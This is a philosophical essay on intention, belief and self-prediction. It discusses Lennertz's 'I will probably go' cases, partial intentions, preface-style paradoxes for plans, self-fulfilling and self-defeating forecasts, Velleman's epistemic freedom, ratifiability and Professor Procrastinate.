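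Marušić could reply that the deposit might help the smoker to quit. He has heard that Charles de Gaulle announced on television that he was giving up smoking, which would have given de Gaulle a special incentive to succeed. But to know whether the deposit is worth the risk, the smoker must estimate how likely he would be to smoke with it and without it, and his belief that he will quit can't give him that estimate.

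The alternative is that he can intend to quit without believing that he will. The philosopher Richard Holton takes this view in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, where he argues that an intention requires at most a partial belief that you will succeed if you try. He defines a resolution as an intention to do something at a certain time, plus a second intention not to abandon the first when temptation comes. This fits the smoker well, since he forms the second intention because he expects to want a cigarette. Other philosophers have suggested that he needs only hope, which he can reasonably have when his evidence doesn't support a belief.

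Marušić objects that a person who thinks he will probably fail should hedge his bets rather than act as if he will succeed. But a smoker who has seriously decided to quit may hedge too. If he expects to weaken on Saturday night, he might ask his sister to stay with him that evening, or arrange to see a doctor again in a month in case he needs more help. These precautions make more sense if he doubts himself than if he is sure he has smoked his last cigarette. They suggest that a person can be serious about a decision without believing he will carry it out.

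### "I will probably go to the store"

Lennertz looks for evidence in an ordinary remark. In Sunday Eggs, his example of the roommates who are out of eggs, your day is free. You say, "I will go to the store today," and express both a belief and an intention. In Friday Eggs, you are out of eggs again after a week of baking cookies, but you have more to do, so you say, "I will probably go to the store today."

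Lennertz argues that you express an intention, or something very like one, as well as confidence that you will go. Suppose you need your car to get to the store, and after speaking to your roommate you lend it to a neighbour for the whole day. Your roommate will probably say, "Dude, what the hell?" If you had only made a forecast, lending the car would have changed your chances of going, but it wouldn't have conflicted with anything you intended to do.

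Lennertz compares Friday Eggs with cases in which the same sentence expresses something else. In a version of his Sleepwalker case, you usually walk to the store in your sleep and are about to take a nap. In Combos, you think going to the store is a bad idea, but you will probably have some drinks later, and you know that a party-size bag of Combos, a snack, will then seem worth the trip.

| Case | What you say | What you convey about your intentions |
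|---|---|---|
| Sunday Eggs | "I will go to the store today" | You intend to go |
| Friday Eggs | "I will probably go to the store today" | You intend to go, at least in some sense |
| Sleepwalker, less predictable version | "I will probably go to the store today" | Nothing |
| Combos | "I will probably go to the store today" | You will probably intend to go later, but don't now |

In Combos, you could lend out your car without being inconsistent, and doing so might even be wise. You are forecasting a decision you haven't made and don't yet approve of.

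Friday Eggs is a problem for two common claims about intention. One is that if you intend to do something, you believe you will do it. The other is that intending to do something commits you to doing it, which means, among other things, that you shouldn't keep reconsidering. Lennertz argues that at least one of these claims is false.

Suppose that on Friday you have an ordinary intention to go to the store, and you say that you'll probably go. Saying "probably" implies that you don't fully believe you will. Lennertz explains this with Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. If everyone came to your party, it would be odd to tell a friend that most people came. Likewise, if you believed you would go to the store, it would be odd to say that you probably would. So you intend to go without believing that you will, which means that intending to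 do something doesn't require believing you will do it.

Suppose instead that your intention is weaker than an ordinary one. On Friday you are leaning towards going and have begun to plan around it, but you could reconsider without doing anything wrong. Lennertz calls this a partial intention. It doesn't fully commit you, so the claim about commitment would be false. A defender could limit the claim to ordinary intentions, but Lennertz thinks it would then be hard to say why a partial intention is an intention at all.

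If you don't go, your roommate has more reason to complain after Sunday Eggs than after Friday Eggs. Perhaps you were less committed on Friday, or perhaps you were just as committed but gave your roommate less reason to rely on you. Lennertz has no firm opinion about which explanation is right.

Marušić and Schwenkler would explain Friday Eggs differently. They discuss several cases in which people seem to intend something they doubt they will do, and argue that the belief and the intention are incomplete in the same way. If Mira worries that the trams won't run on Friday, they would say she intends to go *provided the trams run*, and fully believes she will go provided the trams run. If she thinks she may give in to tiredness, they would say she has only a weak intention to go, which is the same thing as a weak belief that she will.

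Lennertz argues that a conditional intention doesn't explain Friday Eggs. If you had told your roommate that you couldn't get to the store before 8:15 and weren't sure it stayed open until 9:00, they could have worked out that you intended to go if it was open. But on Friday you mention no condition. You might be worried about your other errands, the opening hours or your energy after dinner, and your roommate can understand what you said and repeat it to someone else without knowing which. Also, when the condition of a conditional intention isn't met, you neither carry out the intention nor fail to. Lennertz thinks that on Friday you do one or the other, whatever else happens.

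He is also doubtful about weak intentions. Almost anyone would reconsider almost any plan if offered a billion dollars to do something else. If an intention is weak whenever the person might abandon it under temptation, hardly anyone has a strong one.

Conditions work even less well in the philosopher Al Mele's example of a basketball player who intends to make a free throw although he knows that he might miss. Marušić and Schwenkler say that the player's intention is conditional on his not shooting the ball wrongly, which is close to saying that he intends to make the shot unless he misses it. Yet they argue elsewhere that a runner can't make her decision to run a marathon conditional on her running it. They could reply that the cases differ because giving up a race is a choice and a clumsy shot isn't. Even so, it seems simpler to say that the player intends to make the shot and isn't sure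 that he will.

Lennertz's two explanations may suit different speakers. He credits an anonymous reviewer with pointing out that a person can be uncertain about the world or open to reconsidering. If Mira says "I'll probably go" because she is unsure about the trams, she has finished deciding, and an ordinary intention without full belief describes her well. If she says it because she may change her mind when she is tired, partial commitment fits her better.

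Both explanations also answer Velleman's argument that intending to go involves believing that you will. His evidence is that "I will go, but I don't believe I will" sounds contradictory. Lennertz replies that it is contradictory because "I will go" directly expresses a belief, whether or not intending involves believing. Someone who intends to go but has doubts can say "I'll probably go, but I might not", which sounds natural, unlike "I'll go, but I might not".

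### From "probably" to "might"

Lennertz briefly considers a third version of the Friday case, which his colleague Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt suggested. You tell your roommate, "I may go to the store today." Lennertz doesn't discuss "I might go", but his tests are easy to extend to it.

Suppose the trams are on strike on Friday, and Mira can get to the party only in her own car. She lends the car to a neighbour for the evening. If she had told Jonas "I'll probably go", he could fairly ask why she lent out the car she needed. If she had said only "I might go", he would be more likely to conclude that she had since decided against it. He could still be annoyed that she hadn't told him, because she had asked him to keep the possibility open. But he couldn't accuse her of defeating her own plan, since she hadn't told him she had one.

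A second test is whether Mira's going would count as carrying out an intention. It is natural to say that it would if she had said "I'll probably go", but not if she had said "I might go". Lennertz makes the same observation about "I may go".

The third test uses the sentence "I might go, but I might not", which is a normal thing to say. If "I might go" expressed an ordinary intention to go, "I might not" should express an intention not to, and Mira would have two conflicting intentions. A supporter of partial intentions can say that she has a partial intention to go and another to stay at home, which can be consistent. But it is simpler to say that she hasn't expressed an intention at all, which is one of the replies Lennertz considers.

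He mentions, as a reason to hesitate, having heard that "I will probably go" and "I may go" have the same translation in Mandarin, which might suggest that they can express the same state of mind. This is fairly weak evidence, because one sentence can serve two different purposes, as the English "I will go" does in Sunday Eggs and Sleepwalker.

There are exceptions. If Mira stands up, puts on her coat and says, "I might just get some milk," she has obviously decided to get it. She is understating her intention, perhaps to give the others a chance to object or ask for something. Jonas can tell from the coat. When she says on Monday that she might go to a party on Friday, he has no such evidence, so he shouldn't assume that she intends to go, even weakly.

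Mira may still plan before she decides. On Tuesday, while leaning towards going, she could turn down another invitation for Friday and check that her good shirt is clean. Philosophers who believe in partial intentions think this half-committed planning should be treated as a separate category between wanting and intending.

### Partial intentions

Holton introduced his version of the idea in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008). Suppose Mira wants to see an old friend this weekend, either at a party on Friday or by inviting her to lunch on Sunday. Mira isn't sure that either will work, so she keeps Friday evening free and buys food for Sunday. If she sees her friend at the party, she will cancel the lunch. She has settled on these two options and is no longer comparing every way of meeting her friend. According to Holton, partial intentions, like ordinary ones, cut deliberation short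 and allow people to coordinate their plans.

Holton calls an intention partial if the person also has at least one alternative intention aimed at the same goal. Mira's intention to go to the party is partial by this definition because she also plans the lunch. If she gave up the lunch, her intention to go to the party would become what Holton calls all-out, even if she became no more confident of getting there.

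Marušić points out that this definition doesn't mention doubt. It therefore doesn't fit well with the cases that seem to need partial intentions most. In Friday Eggs, you may have no other plan for getting eggs. The smoker has no second way of quitting, and Mira's worry that she will be too tired is unrelated to Sunday lunch. Holton defines partial intentions this way because he thinks that if something is partial, there should be other parts that make up the whole. Marušić replies that something can be partial simply because it is unfinished.

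One can also describe Mira without partial intentions. She fully intends both to see her friend this weekend and to keep both arrangements open until one of them works. These intentions don't conflict. Holton would have to show that this description leaves something out.

Another proposal is that an intention is partial when the person has only a partial belief that she will succeed. Lennertz thinks this makes the disagreement about Friday Eggs mostly verbal. Everyone would agree that you are fairly confident of going and have a state of mind that guides your planning. They would disagree only about whether to call that state a partial intention, because of the doubt, or an ordinary one, because of the planning.

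Other philosophers treat partial intentions as a matter of degree, like credences. If they are right, Mira might have an intention of degree 0.75 to go. Lennertz finds the comparison weak. If you say, "It is 75 percent probable that I will go to the store," you express a precise credence, but it isn't clear that you express any intention. If you say it is improbable that you will go, and then you go, nobody would say you had carried out a slight intention. A theory of degrees should explain why people can easily express strong partial intentions but can hardly express weak ones.

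### Ten plans

Small doubts about separate plans add up, whether or not intentions come in degrees. Suppose Mira has ten plans for next week, such as visiting the dentist, mending her bike and phoning her aunt, and each has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

| Number of plans | Chance that all of them happen |
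|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

On average, nine of the ten plans will happen, so Mira is right to be confident about each one. But she should expect at least one to fail. The 35% figure depends on the plans being independent. If the only risk were that she might be ill all week, all ten would succeed or fail together, and the chance that they all happened would be 90%.

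This resembles a puzzle about belief called the preface paradox. A historian researches every claim in her book carefully and believes each of them. In the preface, she admits that the book probably contains a mistake. The admission is reasonable, but it means she believes each claim without believing that they are all true.

Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, argues that intentions raise the same puzzle. Many philosophers accept two rules for intentions. You shouldn't intend to do something and also intend not to do it, and if you intend to do each of two things, you should intend to do both. Applied repeatedly, the second rule would require Mira to intend to carry out all ten plans.

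In one of Goldstein's examples, Susan is planning a trip to Europe and wants to visit 20 cathedrals. She works out how and when to get to each, but she can afford only 19 tickets. She is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one cathedral, so she plans all 20 visits and also plans to skip at least one. Her intentions can't all succeed, but Goldstein thinks that she is still perfectly rational and that the two rules can't both be right.

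A critic could say that Susan intends only to *try* to visit each cathedral. Bratman says something similar about a video game player who shoots at two targets that can't both be hit. Goldstein replies that this view becomes less plausible as the number of plans grows. If you learned that your plans for the rest of your life couldn't all succeed, it would be strange to conclude that you had never intended to do any of the things you had planned.

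Even if intentions are beliefs, Mira can intend to do each of the ten things on her list while expecting not to do them all. The historian is in the same position with ordinary beliefs. If the historian can believe every claim in her book and still expect a mistake, Mira can believe that she will do each thing on her list. So a person can believe something while slightly doubting it. This helps Marušić and Schwenkler with Mira's 90% plans, but much less with the smoker, whose chance of failing is far greater than one in ten.

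Goldstein's own solution is that intentions come in degrees and that a rational person's degrees of intention follow the laws of probability. The degree to which Mira intends to mend her bike depends on how strongly she is disposed to do it, to look for ways of doing it, and not to reconsider. She counts as intending to mend it if the degree is high enough. Suppose that 0.85 is enough, that she intends each of her ten plans to degree 0.9, and that the degrees multiply as the chances did. She then counts as intending to carry out each plan but not the whole list, which she intends only to degree 0.35.

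This works well for ten plans but has an odd result for twenty. Mira would intend to carry out all twenty only to degree 0.12. By the laws of probability, the degree to which she intends to leave at least one undone should then be 0.88, which is high enough to count as an intention. Susan does intend to skip a cathedral, because she can't pay for all of them, but Mira wants to finish her whole list. She only expects to miss something, and under Goldstein's rule that expectation counts as an intention.

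Goldstein could reply that Mira isn't disposed to look for ways to miss something, so her degree of intention to miss something is low. But then her degrees of intention would violate the laws of probability, and she would be irrational by his rule. It seems more accurate to say that Mira intends to do each of the twenty things and predicts that she won't manage them all.

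## Forecasts that change the choice they are about

When Mira predicts that she won't finish her list, the prediction probably has little effect on whether she does. Other forecasts affect the act they are about. Suppose Jonas's sister tells Mira on Tuesday that she has put her down as fifty-fifty for the party. That matches Mira's record, and it was a good forecast until Mira heard it. But Mira doesn't like to disappoint someone who is half expecting her, so hearing the forecast makes her more likely to go, and fifty-fifty is now too low.

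The sister could raise the forecast, but then Mira would react to the higher number. To find out whether the corrections ever end, let *p* be the forecast that Mira hears or makes, and let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she goes, given that forecast. The forecast stays correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a value of *p* is a fixed point of *f*.

### Forecasts that stay correct

Suppose that Mira's chance of going is 0.5 if the sister tells her there is no chance she will go and 0.9 if the sister tells her she is certain to, and that it rises evenly in between. Then *f*(*p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*. A forecast of 0.5 gives Mira a 0.7 chance of going. If the sister then tells Mira 0.7, the chance becomes 0.78, and the next two corrections bring it to 0.81 and 0.82. Each correction is 0.4 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts converge to the solution of *p* = 0.5 + 0.4*p*, which is 0.5/0.6,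 or about 0.83.

The sister doesn't need to ring Mira five times. If she knows how Mira reacts to forecasts, she can do the calculation herself and tell Mira once that there is an 83% chance she will come. She could also have written "50%" in her notebook without telling Mira, and that would have been equally correct. The forecasts don't conflict, because 50% is the chance that Mira will come if she hears no forecast, and 83% is the chance that she will come after hearing that figure.

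Sometimes several forecasts would each stay correct. Suppose Mira asks three friends for advice and follows the majority. All three have heard the sister's forecast that Mira will go with probability *p*, and each independently tells her to go with that same probability. The chance that all three tell her to go is *p*³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so she goes with probability *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This equals *p* when *p* is 0, 0.5 or 1.

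These three forecasts behave differently if the sister starts with a slightly wrong number and keeps correcting it.

| Corrections so far | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

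A forecast of exactly 0.5 stays correct, but it is unstable. If the sister says 0.51 instead, Mira's chance of going becomes about 0.515. The gap grows each time the sister corrects her forecast, whereas errors near 0 and 1 shrink.

So the sister could announce that Mira is certain to come, or certain not to, and be right either way. Jonas would then learn very little from her accuracy about how well she understands Mira, because she could have announced the outcome she wanted.

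If *f* is continuous, meaning that Mira's chance of going never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, there is at least one fixed point. A chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so unless 0 or 1 is a fixed point, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is positive when *p* is 0 and negative when *p* is 1. Because this difference never jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between.

This holds even if Mira is contrary. Suppose her chance of going is 1 − *p*, so she is less likely to come the more confidently the sister expects her. A forecast of 0.5 would stay correct. The sister would find it by moving her forecast halfway toward the chance it produces. If she moved it all the way each time, 0.7 would lead to 0.3 and 0.3 back to 0.7.

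### Bob, who defies every forecast he sees

Some people defy any forecast they see, so no forecast shown to them is correct. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. When one test subject, Bob, sees a forecast of whether he will do something, he does it if the stated probability is below 50% and doesn't if it is 50% or more. The machine predicts Bob as accurately as it predicts anyone else when he hasn't seen the forecast. The researchers then ask it to predict what Bob will do after seeing its answer.

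No answer is correct. If Bob sees 30%, he is certain to act, and if he sees 50% or 90%, he is certain not to. His *f*(*p*) is 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for all others. Because it jumps from 1 to 0, the argument about continuous functions doesn't apply to him.

Bob would be easier to predict if he hesitated when the forecast was close to 50%. Suppose his chance of acting falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. The machine could then give him a correct forecast of 50%, but this would be of little use to anyone who wanted to know what he was going to do. Askell excludes this case by considering only agents who don't leave their choices to chance.

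Askell sets out three assumptions that can't all be true. The first is that some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process. The second is that another process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something different. The third is that the second process can receive the first one's prediction about it.

The halting problem in computer science has the same structure. Suppose a programmer had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it would eventually stop or run forever. She could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the checker's answer. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program. We can't rule out the program instead, because anyone who had the checker could easily write it.

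People resolve other puzzles of this kind by denying that the rebellion can succeed. Most philosophers would say that if you travel back in time to kill your grandfather before he has children, in some important sense you can't succeed. Askell thinks this is hard to believe about Bob, who only has to read a number and do the opposite. Another option is to suppose that the machine breaks down whenever the researchers try to show Bob a forecast, but nothing explains why it would. Askell therefore suggests accepting that we can't always predict what people like Bob will do, even with full information about them. She doesn't find this very troubling, since the forecast is one of the causes of what it is supposed to predict.

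The physicist Seth Lloyd used the halting problem to argue that you can't generally know your decision before you make it. No general method can tell whether your deliberation will ever end, he argued, and simulating the deliberation would take at least as much work as going through it. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher of physics Ismael (2019) replies that the amount of work doesn't matter, because even if you had a quick way to simulate your decision, you could look at the result and then do something else. Bob's case supports her, since his rule makes it easy to work out what he will do after seeing any given number.

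So the argument proves that no forecast shown to Bob can be right as long as he reads it and sticks to his rule, but not that his choices are undetermined. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light, built to flash red when someone enters the prediction "green" and green when someone enters "red". An engineer could easily build one from ordinary parts that follow deterministic laws.

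The argument also leaves open the possibility that someone can know what Bob will do. When the researchers see 80% on the machine's screen, they know that he won't do it, and they will be right if they keep this to themselves. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that a forecaster could also prove to Bob afterwards that she had known, by sealing her forecast in an envelope and letting him open it once he has acted. He thinks that if she could do this reliably, it would change Bob's view of himself as much as knowing the forecasts in advance would.

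Aaronson once wrote a simple program that predicted whether a person would press G or H next, based on patterns in their earlier presses. People could press the two keys in any order they liked, and the program was right about 70% of the time. If it had displayed each prediction beforehand, anyone who wanted to could have made it wrong every time by pressing the other key.

### Answers that interfere with what they describe

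Mira can't easily hide a forecast of her own act from herself in a sealed envelope, since she would have to forget what she had written. Askell notes that Bob could be both the prediction machine and the rebel, if he were very good at predicting his own acts and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicted. She finds it more plausible in this case to deny that he can rebel. If Bob can't help forming an accurate prediction between intending to do something and doing it, he will never defy his last prediction.

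In *The Open Universe*, Ismael explains what is special about such predictions using the example of a computer designed to answer any factual question. Someone asks it whether the next word on its screen will be "no". If the screen shows "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it shows "yes", the correct answer was "no". The computer fails because giving its answer changes the fact in question, which Ismael calls negative interference. It doesn't lack information, since another computer could answer the question correctly, and this one could do so at any other time.

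Interference can also be positive, meaning the prediction helps make itself true. If someone asks the computer whether its next word will be "yes", either answer would be correct. In one of Ismael's everyday examples, a man is so worried about losing his lover that his insecurity drives her away. In another, a respected analyst predicts that a share price will rise, and it rises because people believe him. Mira's reaction to the sister's forecast is also positive interference, though it isn't strong enough to make every forecast true.

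Ismael thinks that negative interference explains why the future seems open to us and not just unknown. Until the last second, you can use any prediction of your choice as a reason to choose differently. For example, you might spend all night on a big decision and settle on the cautious option, then angrily do the opposite when your partner says, "Oh, I knew you'd do that." Ismael concludes that you can't have stable beliefs about what you will do until you have chosen.

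This is true of Bob, but it doesn't follow for everyone who could defy a forecast. Mira could stay at home to prove the sister wrong, and the forecast of 83% would still be correct if it allows for that chance. The same is true of a forecast of near certainty, as in Hieronymi's adoption example. You could refuse to adopt a child because your friend predicted that you would adopt one, but if you aren't that kind of person, her prediction can stay correct after you hear it. Ismael acknowledges in a note that fixed points exist under some conditions, and says only that devices like the red and green box won't generally meet those conditions.

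Adlam (2024), in *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?*, uses Ismael's idea to argue for a trade-off between knowing your future and being able to act on it. Suppose you know on Monday that on Tuesday you will eat a cake you baked on Monday. According to Adlam, you can't then refrain from baking the cake, so if you are still deliberating about whether to bake it, you can't know that you will eat it. But your knowledge implies only that you *won't* refrain. You still could, in the sense that you would succeed if you chose to. If you had been going to make that choice, you wouldn't have known that you would eat the cake.

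How much your choices interfere with a forecast depends on what the forecast is about. Ismael points out that her decisions have almost no effect on whether the sun rises, a large effect on whether she raises her hand in the next second, and a smaller one on how much she exercises this month, because her will sometimes fails. She suggests that people form their expectations by treating the decision as free and asking what will happen given each decision they could make. Mira has carried out five of her seven decisions to go to Jonas's parties, so she can estimate a 71% chance of getting there if she decides to go. This estimate helps Mira choose and avoids the problem of interference, but Jonas's sister can't work out how much food to buy from it alone, because she also needs to know how likely Mira is to decide to go.

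### Free to believe either

When a prediction helps make itself true, a person may be able to choose which prediction to make. Velleman's *Epistemic freedom* (1989) defines epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. He thinks we have this freedom about many of our own acts, and that it explains why we feel free even if earlier causes determine everything we do.

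Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's view with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some desire to do each. On this view, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. This gives her an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will go to bed, the extra motive is enough to make her go, and the same is true of staying up. Her decision is whichever of these beliefs she forms, together with her understanding that the belief will make itself true.

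0 and 1 are both fixed points for Tamsin, in the sense used for the sister's forecasts, and she is free to pick either. Velleman adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient. The nurse will do what the doctor says, so he can name either the operating theatre or the ward and be right. Velleman thinks this holds even if the doctor has conclusive evidence of where the patient will end up.

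The doctor can choose between predictions, each of which would be true if he made it. But if the evidence shows conclusively that the patient will go to the theatre, it also shows that he won't send her to the ward. He would have been right if he had said "the ward", but he isn't going to say it. So he can't both be right whatever the evidence shows and have evidence that he will never make one of the predictions.

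Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* quote Velleman's distinction between two kinds of open future. The future is metaphysically open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't settle how it will turn out. It is epistemically open if they leave us more than one way to describe it correctly. Velleman thinks people mistake the second kind for the first. On his view, when Tamsin thinks she might go to bed and might stay up, she has noticed that she could predict either and be right, but she wrongly concludes that nothing has yet determined which she will do.

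Velleman's explanation fits the feeling of having an open choice better than it fits the meaning of "might". When Mira says "I might go", Jonas can also say that she might go, and his statement doesn't depend on his being free to make either prediction come true.

It also applies to fewer choices than one might expect. If Tamsin knew that she was glued to her armchair, or that she hardly wanted to go to bed, believing that she would go wouldn't get her there. Velleman accepts the odd consequence that people can't decide to do what they already very strongly want to do, since predicting that they won't do it wouldn't stop them.

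Positive interference can fall far short of making a forecast accurate, as the smoker from Marušić's example shows. Suppose his chance of quitting for a year is 21% if he is sure he will fail and 51% if he is sure he will succeed, and that it rises evenly in between. Then *f*(*p*) = 0.21 + 0.3*p*, and the only fixed point is 0.3. Being sure he will succeed, rather than fail, would more than double his chance of quitting, but he would still overestimate that chance by 49 percentage points. So although the belief would help him, he is not free, in Velleman's sense, to adopt it.

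Ismael and Joyce avoid some of these difficulties by saying that a decision is a belief about the decision itself. That belief is true even if you don't do what you decided to do. For Ismael, asking yourself "What will I decide?" is like asking a computer which word is about to appear on its screen. Whatever word it displays in answer will be correct. The smoker can therefore be right that he has decided to quit, however unlikely he is to succeed.

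Fernandes objects to both versions. Once Tamsin believes that she will go to bed, she has good evidence that she will, because she knows that believing it makes it true. But before she forms the belief, she has no more evidence for it than for the belief that she will stay up. So the belief is justified at most after she has formed it, which doesn't explain what entitled her to form it. Fernandes thinks that both accounts rely on an unstated assumption that people can believe things at will, and that this ability needs explaining as much as the feeling of freedom does. Her own explanation is that Tamsin feels free partly because she doesn't yet know what she will decide.

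Marušić and Schwenkler could answer part of this objection, since they think a person can form a belief about her own act on practical grounds. Tamsin would believe she will go to bed because sleep seems better to her than another chapter. But then the explanation lies mostly in her reason for going to bed. The fact that either belief would come true if she held it only means that neither would be a mistake about the facts.

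A self-fulfilling prediction can also be a bad one. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* compares people who think they are competent and work at improving with people who think they are incompetent and stop trying. Both may turn out to be right. The post advises choosing whichever self-fulfilling belief is most productive, and claims that someone who could predict himself well enough would never act against his own better judgement. A commenter disagrees, comparing a person to two agents who share a skull, one who makes plans and one who likes lying in bed. Predicting what the second will do doesn't prevent it. Mira would probably agree, since she can foresee on Wednesday that she will be tired on Friday.

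Programs that choose by proving things about their own output can make bad self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a program can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it takes whichever it can prove will give it more money. Let *S* be the statement "If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." If the program proves *S*, it takes the five and gets 5. The claim about the ten is then also true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. The program can work this out from its own code, so it can prove that if *S* is provable, *S* is true. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of *S* exists, and if the program finds it before any other, it takes the five. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. A person avoids it by asking what she would get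 if she took the ten, which she can't learn just from knowing that she won't take it.

### Deliberation that ends without a decision

In Skyrms's model, an agent like Mira, who has a like-minded friend, revises her credences about her own act until they reach an equilibrium, where further revision would leave them unchanged. Mira normally reaches a decision, because becoming more confident of either option makes that option look better. In other cases, becoming confident of an option makes it look worse.

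In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz (2014) gives an example in which you may open one of two boxes, black or white, and keep what is inside. Yesterday, someone who is almost never wrong predicted your choice. If she expected you to choose black, the white box holds a million dollars and the black one holds two dollars. If she expected white, the black box holds a thousand dollars and the white one holds one dollar.

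If you start with a credence of 0.5 in opening each box, the white box is worth half a million dollars to you, and you become more confident that you will open it. But the more confident you are, the more likely it seems that she predicted it and that the thousand dollars is in the black box. The figures in the table are for a predictor who is never wrong, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Your credence that you will open the white box | Value of the white box | Value of the black box | How your credence in white changes |
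|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000.50 | 501.00 | Rises |
| 99% | 10,000.99 | 990.02 | Rises |
| About 99.9% | 999.00 | 999.00 | Stays the same |
| 99.99% | 101.00 | 999.90 | Falls |

Like Bob, you have a reason to do the opposite of whatever you confidently expect to do. But unlike him, you change your credence gradually, so it settles at a point where you strongly lean towards the white box but haven't decided to open it.

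Earlier theorists tried to handle such cases with the rule that you should choose only a ratifiable option, meaning one that still looks best on the supposition that you choose it. Neither box is ratifiable, so neither choice satisfies the rule. The rule does worse when you can also receive one cent for leaving both boxes shut, and the predictor puts nothing in either box if she foresees that you will. Leaving them shut is then the only ratifiable option, because if you are going to do it, the boxes are empty and a cent is the most you can get. But you could be sure of at least a dollar by opening either box. Skyrms's model avoids this result unless you start out very confident that you will leave the boxes shut.

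Schwarz likes the model but questions why discovering that an option is worth more should make you slightly more confident that you will take it, and exactly how much more confident. The model can also lead to a poor outcome when there is more than one equilibrium, since where you end up depends on where you start. An agent who could look ahead and go straight to the best equilibrium would do better. Jonas's sister is in a similar position when three forecasts would stay correct and her first guess determines which one she reaches.

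Schwarz thinks indecision is the right result here, though many people would also object that a theory of choice should tell you what to choose. Suppose you decide on the black box. As you reach for it, you are almost certain that the white box contains a million dollars and that nothing you do now can change this. An adviser who had looked inside would tell you to open the white one. If you decide on the white box instead, you are almost certain that the black one contains far more. He concludes that you should make neither decision, since you would have good reason to abandon either one as soon as you made it.

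He then suggests that people really choose between decisions, not acts. If you are in Damascus and thinking of going to Aleppo, you should consider what would follow from deciding to go, including the cost of hiring a horse and the risk that you will never arrive. If a decision is an option, being undecided to a certain degree could be an option too. Indecision is then ratifiable in the case of the two boxes, and the old rule recommends it. Schwarz himself isn't fully convinced. He wonders how the theory should handle cases where someone punishes you for being undecided, or where you simply dislike leaving things open.

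An opponent could object that if the predictor is always right, everyone who opens the white box finds one dollar and everyone who opens the black box finds two, so people who calmly decide on black do at least as well as anyone who agonises. Schwarz answers that they are knowingly passing up a million dollars, but he admits that this won't persuade people who care only about how much money such choosers tend to get.

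You will still open one box or the other, or walk away. Schwarz explains what you should think before you act, but not what makes you open one box when you have decided on neither. But if he is right, you could say "I might open the white box" even after considering everything relevant, because any firmer answer would give you a reason to change your mind.

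## When a forecast of yourself may count in your decision

Suppose a friend has come into a large sum of money, and you ask what he plans to do with it. He replies, "I'm probably going to take it to the track and gamble it away." You suggest that he save it or repair his house. He agrees that either would be better, but says he was telling you what he will do, not what he should do, and that anyone who knows him would tell you the same. White begins *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* with this conversation, then asks when people may use forecasts of their own behaviour in deciding what to do.

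The friend's forecast may well be accurate, and his family would be wise to take it seriously. But he offers it in place of a decision he could make now, since nothing prevents him from paying the money into a savings account this afternoon. White sees this as what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, here a failure to take responsibility for one's own actions. On Hieronymi's reading of Sartre, such a person pretends that the prediction settles what he will do, although he will go to the track only if he decides to. Sartre also criticised the opposite pretence, in a gambler who treats his resolution to stop as something that will hold without further effort.

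The forecast doesn't help the friend choose, either. White explains why with the choice between getting up and staying in bed. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and you treat this as a reason to get up. If it persuades you, you are no longer likely to stay in bed, so your reason no longer holds. Staying in bed *because* you probably will makes no more sense, since you could prove the forecast wrong by getting up.

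But the friend could use the same forecast well. If he expects to weaken on Saturday, when the races are on, he could ask his sister today to look after the money. He would be using a prediction about Saturday to decide what to do today. People who know they procrastinate or lose their temper often have to plan this way, and such planning can be hard to tell from making excuses.

### Professor Procrastinate

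An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a colleague's new book. The colleague thinks clearly but writes badly, and Procrastinate would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. If he declines, someone else will write a passable review. If he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review. He could write it, since he isn't ill and has no compulsion, but he wouldn't. Baker tells roughly this story in *Knowing Yourself*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version, about a student's paper, to the philosopher Holly Smith.

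Philosophers called actualists think that Procrastinate should decline. They compare what would happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined, and a passable review from declining is better than no review from accepting. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. He could go on to write an excellent review, and only his own free choices would prevent it.

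Suppose an excellent review is worth 10, a passable one 6, and no review 0. The right answer depends on how Procrastinate treats the later act of writing.

| How he treats the writing | Value of accepting | Value of declining | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a fact: he won't write | 0 | 6 | Decline |
| As a choice he can make correctly | 10 | 6 | Accept |
| As uncertain, with a 30% chance that he writes | 3 | 6 | Decline |
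| As uncertain, with a 70% chance that he writes | 7 | 6 | Accept |

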